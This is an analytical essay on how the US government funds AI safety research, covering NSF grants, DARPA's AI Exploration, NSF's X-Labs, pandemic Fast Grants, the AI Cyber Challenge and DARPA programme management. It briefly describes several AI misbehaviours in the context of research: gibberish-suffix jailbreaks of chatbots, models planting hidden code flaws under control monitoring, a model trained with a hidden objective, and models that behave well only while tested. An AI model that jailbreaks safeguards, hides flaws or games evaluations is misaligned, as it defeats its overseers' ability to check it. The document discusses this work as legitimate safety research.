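# Fast Federal Funding for AI Safety Research: DARPA-Style Programmes, Consortia and Their Track Record

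## Why governments fund AI safety research, and how they usually do it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems understandable, reliable, controllable and resistant to attack. Companies, charities and governments all fund it. The US government usually does so through grants. A university scientist proposes a project, other scientists review it, and an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for it. Since 2025, policy writers and the White House have pressed for faster funding, usually modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that pays outside teams to attempt hard technical problems within a few years. American agencies now often avoid the word "safety" and call this work "assurance", "security" or "reliability" instead.

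### What the research covers

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in one of its Claude models that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This was good evidence that the pattern helped cause the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying the topic.

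Research on control looks for ways to use a model safely even though it may be working against its users. In 2023 a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had a strong model write code, assuming that it might plant hidden flaws. A weaker model that the team trusted flagged the most suspicious pieces for closer checking.

Adversarial robustness means resistance to people who try to make a system fail. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a forbidden request could get a chatbot to comply. Strings they tuned on freely downloadable models often worked on commercial ones too.

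Assurance means producing evidence that a system will behave as required under stated conditions. In 2017, a Stanford team did this for neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Using a mathematical solver, the team proved that the networks would respond properly across whole ranges of positions and speeds. It also found a case in which one of them would not.

### The case for public money

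Companies have good reasons to fix some of these faults themselves, because a chatbot that gives bad answers loses customers and a self-driving car that crashes brings lawsuits. Jam Kraprayoon (2025) accepts this in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group in Washington, and identifies problems that the market is likely to neglect. Understanding why large models develop unexpected abilities takes expensive basic research that is unlikely to lead to a product soon. Protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states may take years, and companies can fail to coordinate on it when no buyer has clearly asked for the result. No firm has a strong reason to prevent the failures that could arise when many AI agents interact, because nobody knows which firm would be liable.

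The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, made a related argument in a 2025 essay. A misused model could harm the public far more than it harms the company that built it. Even a careful company would then spend too little on prevention if it weighed only its own losses.

The obvious objection to government funding is that the leading AI companies already do much of this research and are better placed to do it. They have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists. In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*), but it dissolved the team responsible the following year. In 2026 Anthropic reported that safety work took 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in a sample week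 in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

The 6% figure is hard to interpret because it covers one week at one company, and the draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research. In the same document, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that its returns are unclear. A firm in that position will favour safety work that also improves its product. Gan adds that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from research on making models more capable, and that honest safety research can advance both.

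So the reply works against a crude version of the argument, in which companies do nothing, but it is weaker against Kraprayoon's version, which concerns particular kinds of work. The reply also leaves a government with the awkward duty of showing that its money pays for research the companies would not have done anyway.

Estimates of total spending vary widely depending on what they count. IFP estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year and accounts for about 2% of published AI papers. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, publishes a table of donors in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. The table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Those totals include policy work and training as well as technical research, and they count some money more than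 once. More than half of the 2026 total is a $1 billion allocation by one donor, Coefficient Giving, for catastrophic risks in general. The table leaves out what governments and companies spend on their own programmes.

Both numbers are small compared with the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in generative AI alone at $33.9 billion in 2024. It also lists a British scheme for protecting society against AI-related harms, which offers seed grants of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in all. A projection in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts worldwide AI spending at $2.52 trillion in 2026. Still, the case for federal money was easier to make at $100 million a year than at $1.85 billion. Because charitable funds are growing so fast, scarcity alone is a weaker reason for a new federal programme than it was in 2025, and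 more of the argument has to rest on the work that charities and companies leave undone.

### How an ordinary grant works

Congress gave NSF a formal role in AI research through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NSF fills that role mostly through grants. The act is one of the laws behind the agencies' work described in the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026).

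A grant usually begins with a call, which NSF calls a solicitation, that sets out the topic, the deadline and the maximum award. Researchers commonly have about three months to write a proposal, built around a project description of up to fifteen pages. The university submits the proposal because it will receive the money. An NSF programme officer, normally a scientist in the field, then sends it to outside experts, traditionally at least three. They write separate reviews or meet as a panel, and judge the proposal's intellectual merit (what it would add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what good it would do society). Their reviews are advisory, and the programme officer also considers the budget and the programme's other projects before recommending an award or a rejection. If a division director agrees to an award, a separate grants office checks the finances and releases the money.

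NSF aims to give most applicants an answer within six months. Counting the time to write the proposal and the financial checks after the decision, applicants can reasonably expect ten months to a year between the call and the money. In the years before 2025, the agency funded a little over a quarter of proposals, and a research grant averaged very roughly $200,000 a year for three years. In computer science, the standing programme long offered up to $600,000 over three years for a small project and up to $1.2 million over four years for a medium one. Grant holders report once a year and are otherwise largely free to change direction as the work develops.

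IFP complains that researchers in this system wait up to 20 months for grant funding and spend almost half their time on paperwork. The 20-month figure is an upper limit and covers American science funding in general. The paperwork figure is similar to the result of a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of agencies and universities, in which researchers estimated that administrative requirements took about 44% of their time on federally funded projects. That share includes ethics approvals, purchasing and progress reports as well as applications, so faster decisions would remove only some of it. Even a ten-month wait is long in this field, because developers will often have replaced the model a proposal was meant to study before the research begins.

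The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 sorts federal awards by their purpose. An agency signs a contract to buy goods or services for its own use, such as a software tool for its analysts. It makes a grant to support work that serves the public when it expects to take little part in that work. A cooperative agreement also supports work for the public, but the agency expects its own staff to take a substantial part, for instance by helping to plan experiments. Congress has also let some agencies sign "other transactions", which are exempt from most of the rules that apply to these three forms.

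DARPA instead lets one official, a programme manager who serves a fixed term of a few years, decide what to fund, with advice from outside reviewers. The manager picks a technical goal, chooses several teams to pursue it, sets milestones that each team must reach to keep its funding, and can stop the teams that fall short. This is called the ARPA model, after the agency's original name when the Eisenhower administration founded it in 1958, following the Soviet launch of Sputnik. American officials have copied the model for intelligence (IARPA), energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and Britain has copied it in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

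### Two proposals from the summer of 2025

Kraprayoon's memo, which FAS published on 10 June 2025, tried to apply several of these methods to AI safety at once. Its main proposal was a consortium for research on AI assurance and security. DARPA and NSF would jointly lead it, using other transactions to bring together government, AI companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early use of the results, shared rights to the inventions and help from government-funded researchers with their "deployment challenges".

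That last promise is in tension with the memo's case for public money, because a company has more reason to pay for work on its own deployment problems than on any others. Kraprayoon needed to offer some inducement, since researchers cannot study the most advanced models unless the companies give them access. But the more the consortium worked on what its corporate members wanted, the less it would do for the neglected problems that justified it.

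Kraprayoon proposed other funding tools to accompany the consortium, matched to the maturity of the research. NSF would support basic work through small, fast grants. Where researchers could set a clear technical target, agencies would offer prizes or back "focused research organisations", temporary teams set up to build one thing. DARPA and IARPA would take on riskier projects with national security uses. A fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including its grant budget, would support young researchers and recruit others to run the fast grants for fixed terms. Kraprayoon thought agencies could begin under existing law by redirecting 5–10% of their current AI research funds, though on a smaller scale.

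Six weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, archived as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness recommended a technology development programme led by DARPA, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also recommended making the same three subjects priorities in the next national plan for AI research, and proposed a "hackathon" in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

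Like Kraprayoon, the White House paired DARPA with NSF, though this does not prove influence, and its reasoning was different. It was concerned that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It did not mention market failure here. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, noted that the same unpredictability makes generative AI hard to trust even when the stakes are lower. The White House set no budget or deadline for its recommendation and did not define "control". The closest programme to what it recommended is AI Forge, run jointly by DARPA and NSF, which funds one-year university projects on the same three subjects and on assurance.

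The testing centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the move as continuing its core mission. Earlier that year Britain had turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* presents as part of a general retreat from the word "safety". In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

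On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also tasks the centre with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. As a partner, the centre can supply a research programme with testing expertise and industry contacts, but it also has commercial and diplomatic duties.

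### Four yardsticks

Judging the track record of any of these methods requires more than a list of funded projects. Speed is the simplest thing to measure, as the time from the publication of a call to the day a team can spend the money. Measuring only to the day the agency names the winners makes the process look faster than it is, because negotiations over the award can still take months.

Technical results are harder to judge. The best test is whether a team reached a goal that the sponsor set beforehand, preferably as measured by someone else. Without such a goal, almost any project can pass for a success. In support of fast grants, Kraprayoon quoted a finding that an earlier NSF scheme had led to "transformative" results in more than 10% of its projects. The memo gives no equivalent rate for ordinary grants, so the figure doesn't show whether the fast ones did better.

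Transition means getting a result from the research programme to someone who uses it. Whether a transition counts as a success depends on why the government funded the research. If the armed forces adopted a tool and no company did, it would serve the Action Plan's purpose but only part of Kraprayoon's. Government can also create users through its purchasing. In its response to the plan, FAS repeated its view that federal purchasers should prioritise interpretable AI, especially for high-stakes uses.

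Finally, a programme can train people, who in a small field may matter more than any single paper. Evaluators can measure this by counting how many students and newcomers a programme brought in and how many still work on the subject some years later. An American doctorate commonly takes five years or more, so a one-year award usually pays for only part of someone's training. Evaluators also have to decide how to count graduates who join AI companies, where they may continue safety research or may work on making models more capable.

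## Faster ways to award money: other transactions, small grants and prizes

An ordinary NSF grant takes ten months to a year, and faster instruments shorten different parts of that process. The agency can write a simpler agreement with an other transaction, skip outside review with a small discretionary award, or skip the proposal with a prize and pay for a finished result. Each option also removes a check on how the agency spends public money.

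### Other transactions

Congress first allowed other transactions in 1958, for NASA, and let DARPA use them for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993. The Pentagon's authority is now in Title 10 of the US Code, where section 4021 covers research and section 4022 covers prototypes, including software. NSF has its own authority in 42 U.S.C. 19116, part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

A company that signs a standard research contract has to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. If the government reimburses its costs, the company needs an accounting system that federal auditors accept, and it has to pass many of the contract's clauses on to its subcontractors. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the company may keep ownership of its inventions, but the government gets a free licence and can, in narrow circumstances, force the owner to license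 them to others. None of these rules applies automatically to an other transaction, so the two sides can write their own terms on accounts, audits and inventions. That could matter to an AI company with little experience of federal contracts and strong views about who may use its models.

For a prototype, Congress generally requires the Pentagon either to involve a small business, a nonprofit research institution or a company that does little traditional defence work, or to get outside parties to pay at least a third of the cost. For research under section 4021, outside parties should match the government's money where practicable. Laws against fraud and bribery still apply.

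Other transactions remove more protection from competitors and the public than from the government. A losing bidder for an ordinary contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, and the protest usually halts work while GAO examines it. If the agency used an other transaction instead, GAO will generally consider only whether it had the right to do so. Oracle won a protest on that ground in 2018, after the Army tried to turn a cloud-computing prototype into a production deal that the Pentagon first valued at up to $950 million. The Army had not provided for a production deal when it invited bids for the prototype. Section 4021 also lets the Pentagon withhold proposals and confidential technical information from freedom-of-information requests for five years. That secrecy could be a serious drawback for AI safety research, which other laboratories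 need to check and reuse.

DARPA has made awards faster by writing the terms beforehand, because two sides that are free to negotiate everything can take longer to agree than to sign a standard form. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration* (2018) came with proposal templates and a model agreement, so applicants could see what they would be signing. The agency's Biological Technologies Office went further, saving proposers weeks if they gave up the chance to bargain. For projects of up to $2 million, it promised an award within 30 days of telling a proposer it had won, provided that the proposer had accepted preset terms in its application.

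Payment usually depends on results. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2023), a template for small companies, includes a schedule of milestones and payments. The government can therefore stop paying when the work stalls and has less need to audit how the company spent each dollar.

### NSF's X-Labs

The largest recent test of the method outside defence is X-Labs, a ten-year, $1.5 billion initiative that NSF announced on 14 May 2026. NSF wants independent, full-time teams to build "platform technologies", meaning tools that other researchers and companies can build on.

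The X-Labs application starts with a written proposal of at most eight pages, roughly half the length of an ordinary project description, and a conflict-of-interest statement. NSF's solicitation gives roughly equal weight to the team and to the clarity of its goal. NSF invites the strongest applicants to give an oral presentation online, and they submit slides, a budget and a milestone plan about five business days beforehand. Federal and outside experts write individual reviews, NSF staff rank the teams, and an agreements officer chooses among them, also considering the balance of the whole group. X-Labs therefore keeps expert review but leaves more of the final judgement to officials.

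Winners first enter Phase 0, a planning period of 9 to 12 months that pays up to $1.5 million. Those that pass a second selection go on to Phase 1, which lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year. NSF pays only for milestones it has accepted. In Phase 1, some payments are for quarterly reports and keep the team running, but most of the money should be for measurable technical progress. NSF expects good teams to miss some of the riskier targets and will let them renegotiate. At the maximum rate, ten teams funded for three years would use the whole $1.5 billion.

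A Phase 1 team must also be largely independent of any parent institution. Under the solicitation's test, a university could not control the team's hiring, spending, research direction or inventions. This requirement addresses delays within universities, which faster federal decisions would not shorten.

NSF left much else to negotiation. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that officials could not give firm answers about ownership of inventions or spending on laboratories, and had not yet written the criteria for Phase 1. It called the programme "hastily thrown-together". That is a little harsh, because NSF had asked for public comments in December 2025, and the solicitation said the Phase 1 criteria would resemble those for the oral stage. The uncertainty still burdens applicants, because a scientist may have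 to give up a university post to run an X-Lab and would want to know the terms first.

The schedule also looks slower when the planning phase is separated from the main award. According to NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging*, the announcement for one of the opening topics, proposals were due on 13 July 2026 and oral presentations ran from 17 to 21 August. The planning phase (Phase 0) was to begin in November, about six months after the call, and the main award (Phase 1) in August 2027, nearly fifteen months after the call. An ordinary grant would probably have arrived sooner, although for a far smaller sum. As of early December 2026, NSF had not listed any awards on its page for the initiative.

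None of the five topics announced in 2026 is AI safety. The closest, which NSF introduced in September as "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems" and later renamed "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", concerns AI that works in the physical world. The general rules exclude projects whose main purpose is to build a testbed, which might rule out a facility for testing AI systems. They also exclude technologies that already attract substantial private investment, which might rule out some interpretability work. However, NSF wants X-Labs to take on problems that companies and universities have too little reason to solve, which is close to Kraprayoon's case for public money. The agency asked in September for suggestions for further topics, so AI safety could be proposed.

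### Small, fast awards

DARPA launched AI Exploration in July 2018 to test ideas before committing to a full programme. According to DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the agency aimed to start work within three months of announcing each opportunity and to learn within 18 months of the award whether the idea was feasible. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Program to Expedite Exploratory Research Work* (2018) reports that the agreements were other transactions for prototypes, with each agreement worth up to $1 million.

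The scheme works through a standing announcement, which sets the general rules for about a year, and short calls issued under it on particular topics. One of these, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, sought ways to identify the tools behind attacks on machine-learning systems. DARPA (2019) again said it intended to make awards within 90 days of posting a call. The agency reopened the scheme in December 2024, and HigherGov's listing, *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), describes a feasibility phase of three to nine months and a second phase of nine to 15 months, with a combined limit of 18 months. DARPA may decide to pay only for the feasibility phase. The ceiling is still $1 million, and DARPA asks some recipients to share the cost, according to Sweetspot's listing, *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*.

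AI Exploration's 90 days must cover writing proposals, judging them and negotiating agreements. In an ordinary DARPA call, writing alone can take most of that time. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a 2024 DARPA programme on the mathematics of what AI systems can be guaranteed to do, gave applicants 70 days, from 4 June to 13 August, to write full proposals. The shorter schedule favours people who already have a team and know how DARPA works over newcomers to AI safety, whom a public programme might especially want to attract. The 90 days are a target, and the announcements don't show how often DARPA has met it.

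NSF staff decide on two types of small award without outside review. EAGER (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) supports untested ideas, and RAPID supports work that cannot wait, such as collecting data after a disaster. An applicant first talks to a programme officer and, if the officer is interested, sends a short proposal. NSF has raised the limits on both awards, to $400,000 for EAGER (from $300,000) and $300,000 for RAPID (from $200,000), according to UCSF's guidance for its researchers. The same changes cut the minimum for an ordinary proposal to two reviewers, one of whom may work at NSF, which brings ordinary grants somewhat closer to the fast ones.

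Dropping outside review risks favouritism. A programme officer may back familiar people or fashionable ideas, and nobody outside the agency will have read the proposal. The small sums limit the damage. Supporters of these grants also think that outside reviewers reject unusual ideas too often, so skipping review might improve the choice of projects as well as speed it up.

### Did NSF's fast grants work?

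The best-known evidence comes from an evaluation of Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), which NSF ran from 1990 to 2006 and then replaced with EAGER and RAPID. The figure that Kraprayoon quoted comes from this evaluation. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes the work, which the research institute SRI International did for NSF. SGER made 4,972 awards worth $284 million in total, or less than $60,000 each on average. Proposals ran to a few pages. Because applicants usually talked to an officer before applying, 76% succeeded in 2005, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals.

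The evaluators interviewed 20 NSF programme managers and, in 2008, sent a survey to more than 4,000 recipients, of whom 80% replied. They also looked at publications, citations and patents. To find examples of "transformative" research, they started with projects that recipients or NSF officers had identified, then searched citations and other documents to confirm that the results mattered. They preferred projects funded before 2002, because the importance of a result often takes years to become clear.

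They linked more than 10% of projects to transformative results. In one, researchers tested whether a tiny pore in a membrane could detect strands of genetic material. No refereed paper had yet proposed sequencing DNA that way, and the work became a foundation for a new sequencing method. Two-thirds of the recipients who replied had based a regular proposal on their results or planned to. Among those known to have applied, 73% won an award.

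This is decent evidence that a small, quick grant can start something important, but much weaker evidence of how well the scheme worked. There was no control group of ordinary grants, and Wagner and Alexander argue that a valid one was impossible. The people who initially judged the projects' importance had either received the money or awarded it. "Transformative" has no fixed threshold, and before they began, the evaluators had expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes. The 73% success rate for later proposals has similar problems, because these researchers had already impressed an NSF officer.

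Commentators also disagree about what the headline figure shows. David, in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, treats one success in ten as proof that the scheme was "wildly effective". He runs a charity that makes small grants, and he wants NSF to make more of them. Wagner and Alexander also call the scheme highly successful, but they add that a truly high-risk programme should succeed only in a few cases, so a rate above 10% suggests that officers were still choosing fairly safe projects. The survey gives this some support, since only a quarter of recipients said an extremely important factor in their decision was that a review panel might have found the idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too much at odds with accepted views.

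The evaluators found that, contrary to their expectations, the grants mostly didn't train students, because the awards were too short for researchers to recruit them and finish the work. This counts against relying on small, fast grants alone in a field that is short of people.

Officers also used the scheme very little. A 2001 review put its share of NSF's operating budget at about 0.6%, although the agency could have spent up to 5% on it. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks. Use has stayed low under EAGER and RAPID. David reports that their combined share was below 3% even in 2020, when the pandemic produced a wave of urgent projects. To address this, Kraprayoon proposes recruiting people on fixed terms to run fast grants, and David makes a similar proposal. If officers have too little incentive to use these grants, higher ceilings alone will do little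 to increase their use.

Other evaluators have made fairer comparisons. One British scheme chose risky social-science projects from anonymous two-page applications. For its *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, Technopolis asked senior academics to compare the scheme's results with those of standard grants without knowing which was which. The National Institutes of Health compared its own high-risk awards with a similar high-risk scheme and with standard grants, though NIH (2021) warned that small samples made its survey results too imprecise for firm conclusions. NSF could now do better than it did with SGER. In October 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience to study new ways of reviewing and funding research. It could, for instance, randomly assign equally promising AI safety proposals to fast awards or ordinary review, then have experts judge the results blind.

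### Fast Grants during the pandemic

Private donors awarded money even faster. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants for research on COVID-19. Scientists could apply in under half an hour, and the organisers promised decisions within 48 hours. They eventually raised more than $50 million and funded over 260 projects.

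In 2021 the founders published results from a survey of recipients. About 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. If those answers are right, speed made a large difference even to established scientists at rich universities.

But the donors were asking people they had paid, who had good reason to answer favourably, and nobody asked the rejected applicants whether they had done their work anyway. The pandemic was also unusual because the goal was obvious, thousands of scientists wanted to drop their normal work, and a delay of a few months clearly meant more deaths. Fast grants for AI safety could similarly help researchers study a newly released model, but they would help much less with slow theoretical work.

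Private donors also had fewer people to answer to. A federal agency has to give applicants reasons, check for conflicts of interest and be ready to defend its choices to Congress. Some of that work takes longer than 48 hours, even with a short application form.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

With a prize, the government publishes a goal and pays those who do best, so it does not need to predict who will succeed. Congress has given the Pentagon separate authority to award prizes, in 10 U.S.C. 4025. In August 2023 DARPA used a prize to attract teams that could build AI systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, the freely available code on which much commercial and public infrastructure runs. ARPA-H, the health research agency, joined as a partner because hospitals depend on such code.

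Seven of the 42 entrants advanced from a semifinal in August 2024, in which the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. The prize money totalled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024). Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, each finalist received $2 million, and the top three teams in the final a year later shared $8.5 million. DARPA therefore paid more than two-thirds of the money before the final, which reduced the usual drawback of a prize, that only people with money of their own can afford to compete.

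For the final, DARPA gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit, donated by AI companies, for using commercial language models. The systems then ran with no human help for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, describes the scoring. An input that proved a flaw existed, usually by making the program crash, earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six. Teams could also gain or lose up to seven points depending on how well they grouped their findings about the same flaw, since a muddled report wastes a developer's time. Late submissions earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total.

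The organisers changed the scoring rules after the semifinal. Until then, a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for repairing it, which hurt teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied patches for 11 real flaws. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%.

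DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, and compares it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders who report bugs. The comparison is generous. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the figure covers computing and model use for each successful submission, which could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on a bug report or a grouping of findings. The seven teams often submitted work on the same flaws. They spent $359,000 on computing and models in all, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. Neither figure includes two years of engineering or the prize money.

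Winning also depended on reliability. Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, scored 392.8 points, far ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, since several rivals' systems partly or wholly stopped working during the six days. Processing one piece of software took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down two strong teams' systems. Several of the study's authors are at Georgia Tech, but not all of its findings flatter the winner. It found that existing techniques could solve about half of the challenges, and that a system that applied them reliably would have come in the top three.

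The competition also produced new capabilities. Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it crashes, on every planted flaw. Fuzzing missed 29 flaws, and the competitors' systems found 22 of those, mostly thanks to language models. DARPA made releasing the systems' code a condition of the prize, and together with ARPA-H it offered a further $1.4 million for putting the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses. Both measures are meant to help the transition to practical use, which a prize for a laboratory result can easily leave out.

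### What a prize can score

This contest worked because the organisers had planted the flaws themselves and so knew the answers. They wrote most of the flaws afresh so that language models could not have memorised them. A computer could check whether an input crashed a program and whether a repair stopped the crash without breaking anything else. Zhang and colleagues still had experts examine patches by hand, because a patch can pass automatic tests without properly fixing the flaw. A sponsor that cannot define success this closely will either argue with the entrants about who won or reward entries that score well without doing what it wanted.

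Some AI safety problems fit this pattern. For adversarial robustness, a sponsor could publish a list of things a model must refuse to do, then pay teams that break the model's defences and teams that build defences that withstand attack. The score would be clear, though it would not cover attacks that nobody tried. Redwood Research's control experiments could also become a contest, because the organisers would know which pieces of code contained hidden flaws and could count how many each team's monitoring caught.

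Interpretability is harder because nobody has an answer key for what goes on inside an ordinary large model. Researchers can make one by training a model to have a secret. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four groups of researchers to find it, and three did. A prize could reuse that design, though a method that finds a deliberately planted objective might not find one that arose by accident in training.

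Prize contests may be unable to score capable models for hidden intentions. A model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends, so a contest for the best-behaved system could reward the one best at detecting tests. A sponsor also could not set a fair target for failures among many interacting AI agents, one of Kraprayoon's neglected problems, because researchers still have to work out what those failures would look like. Such work needs money before there is a result to judge, which means a grant or an agreement with milestones that the team can revise.

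### Days from call to award

The Department of Energy opened a large call in March 2026 for its Genesis Mission, which brings AI, supercomputers and experimental facilities together to speed up science. It announced awards in July and twelve more, called Phase II awards, on 9 October. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes one of the twelve. The team includes MIT, Cornell, three national laboratories, Nvidia and Anthropic, and will train AI models to correct errors in quantum computers. None of this is safety research, but it suggests that a civilian agency can choose among ambitious scientific projects in a few months.

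| Award | Call | Award or start | Days | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NSF grant | – | – | about 300–365 | Reasonable expectation, call to money |
| DARPA AI Exploration | – | – | 90 | Target, call to award |
| Genesis Mission | March 2026 | July 2026 | 92–152 | Actual, call to announcement |
| X-Labs (sensing and imaging), Phase 0 | 14 May 2026 | November 2026 | 171–200 | Plan, call to start of work |
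| X-Labs (sensing and imaging), Phase 1 | 14 May 2026 | August 2027 | 444–474 | Plan, call to start of work |
| AI Cyber Challenge, semifinal | 9 August 2023 | 11 August 2024 | 368 | Actual, launch to results |
| AI Cyber Challenge, final | 9 August 2023 | 8 August 2025 | 730 | Actual, launch to results |

A range means that only the month is known. The Genesis figure stops at the announcement, so it excludes any negotiation that followed. The AI Cyber Challenge times look long because they include the research. Its teams had already built their systems when DARPA named the winner, whereas a team that wins an AI Exploration award on day 90 still has up to 18 months of work ahead.

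## Programme managers, milestones and early termination

An NSF officer rarely interferes with a grant once it has begun, but a DARPA programme manager visits the teams, changes their targets and decides at each phase whether to keep funding them. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran for four and a half years and cost $80 million, is a useful example because the official who created it has written about the programme manager's job.

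### From an idea to a call

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, worked at DARPA from 2011 to 2014. She wanted to build vehicles that hackers could not take over, using formal methods, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. In *Serving as a DARPA PM*, Fisher (2021) recalls the conventional wisdom that such methods worked only on toy problems.

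DARPA hires managers from universities, companies and other parts of government. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts their usual term at three to five years. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, the agency now offers two years, extendable to four, and asks applicants to send a programme idea with their CV. Fisher kept her post at Tufts, which paid her salary and billed DARPA for it. Secondments like this make it easier to recruit academics, but they also raise the problem of managers funding their former employers.

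Managers usually develop an idea by answering the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, which George Heilmeier wrote when he was the agency's director in the 1970s. What is the goal, stated without jargon? How do people do it today, and what holds them back? What is new about the approach, and why should it work? Who would care if it worked? What are the risks? What will it cost? How long will it take? What mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded?

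HACMS had an unusually good final test. In 2017, three years after Fisher left, a team of professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The hackers knew the system well and started with full control of one section of the helicopter's mission computer. They tried to break out of that section and disrupt the flight, but failed. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at a conference to break into a small HACMS drone by radio, but nobody succeeded.

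Fisher also asks why DARPA in particular should pay. The health agency ARPA-H requires its managers to consider whether everyone could afford and use the result, and how other people might misuse the programme (ARPA-H, 2024). Misuse is a concern for much AI safety research too, since a better way to test a model's defences is also a better way to attack it.

A manager with good answers gets half an hour to present them to DARPA's leaders and another half-hour for questions. Soon afterwards, the leaders either approve the programme or send the manager back to improve it. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, describe approval by the head of the manager's office and then by the agency's director, but warn that practice varies a great deal. Sometimes DARPA first funds small "seedling" studies to test the central idea. In the 2000s, the director himself drove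 many of the programmes.

The manager then writes the call, holds an open day for possible applicants and picks the teams with help from a committee of government experts. Fisher reports that new managers take roughly one to six months to get a first programme approved. At ARPA-E, the energy agency, design can take up to 18 months of a three-year term, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Speed figures that count from the call leave this time out. An agency that had to hire someone to design its first AI safety programme could wait a year or more before publishing a call.

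### Rival teams, separate testers

A manager usually funds several approaches to the same problem because nobody knows which will work. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, always backs more than one and has independent laboratories measure progress every six to twelve months. Jason Matheny, its former director, said in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) that teams compete on common metrics and that those that aren't succeeding usually lose their funding at a yearly review. In 2017 Matheny said the testing took a quarter of IARPA's budget, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017).

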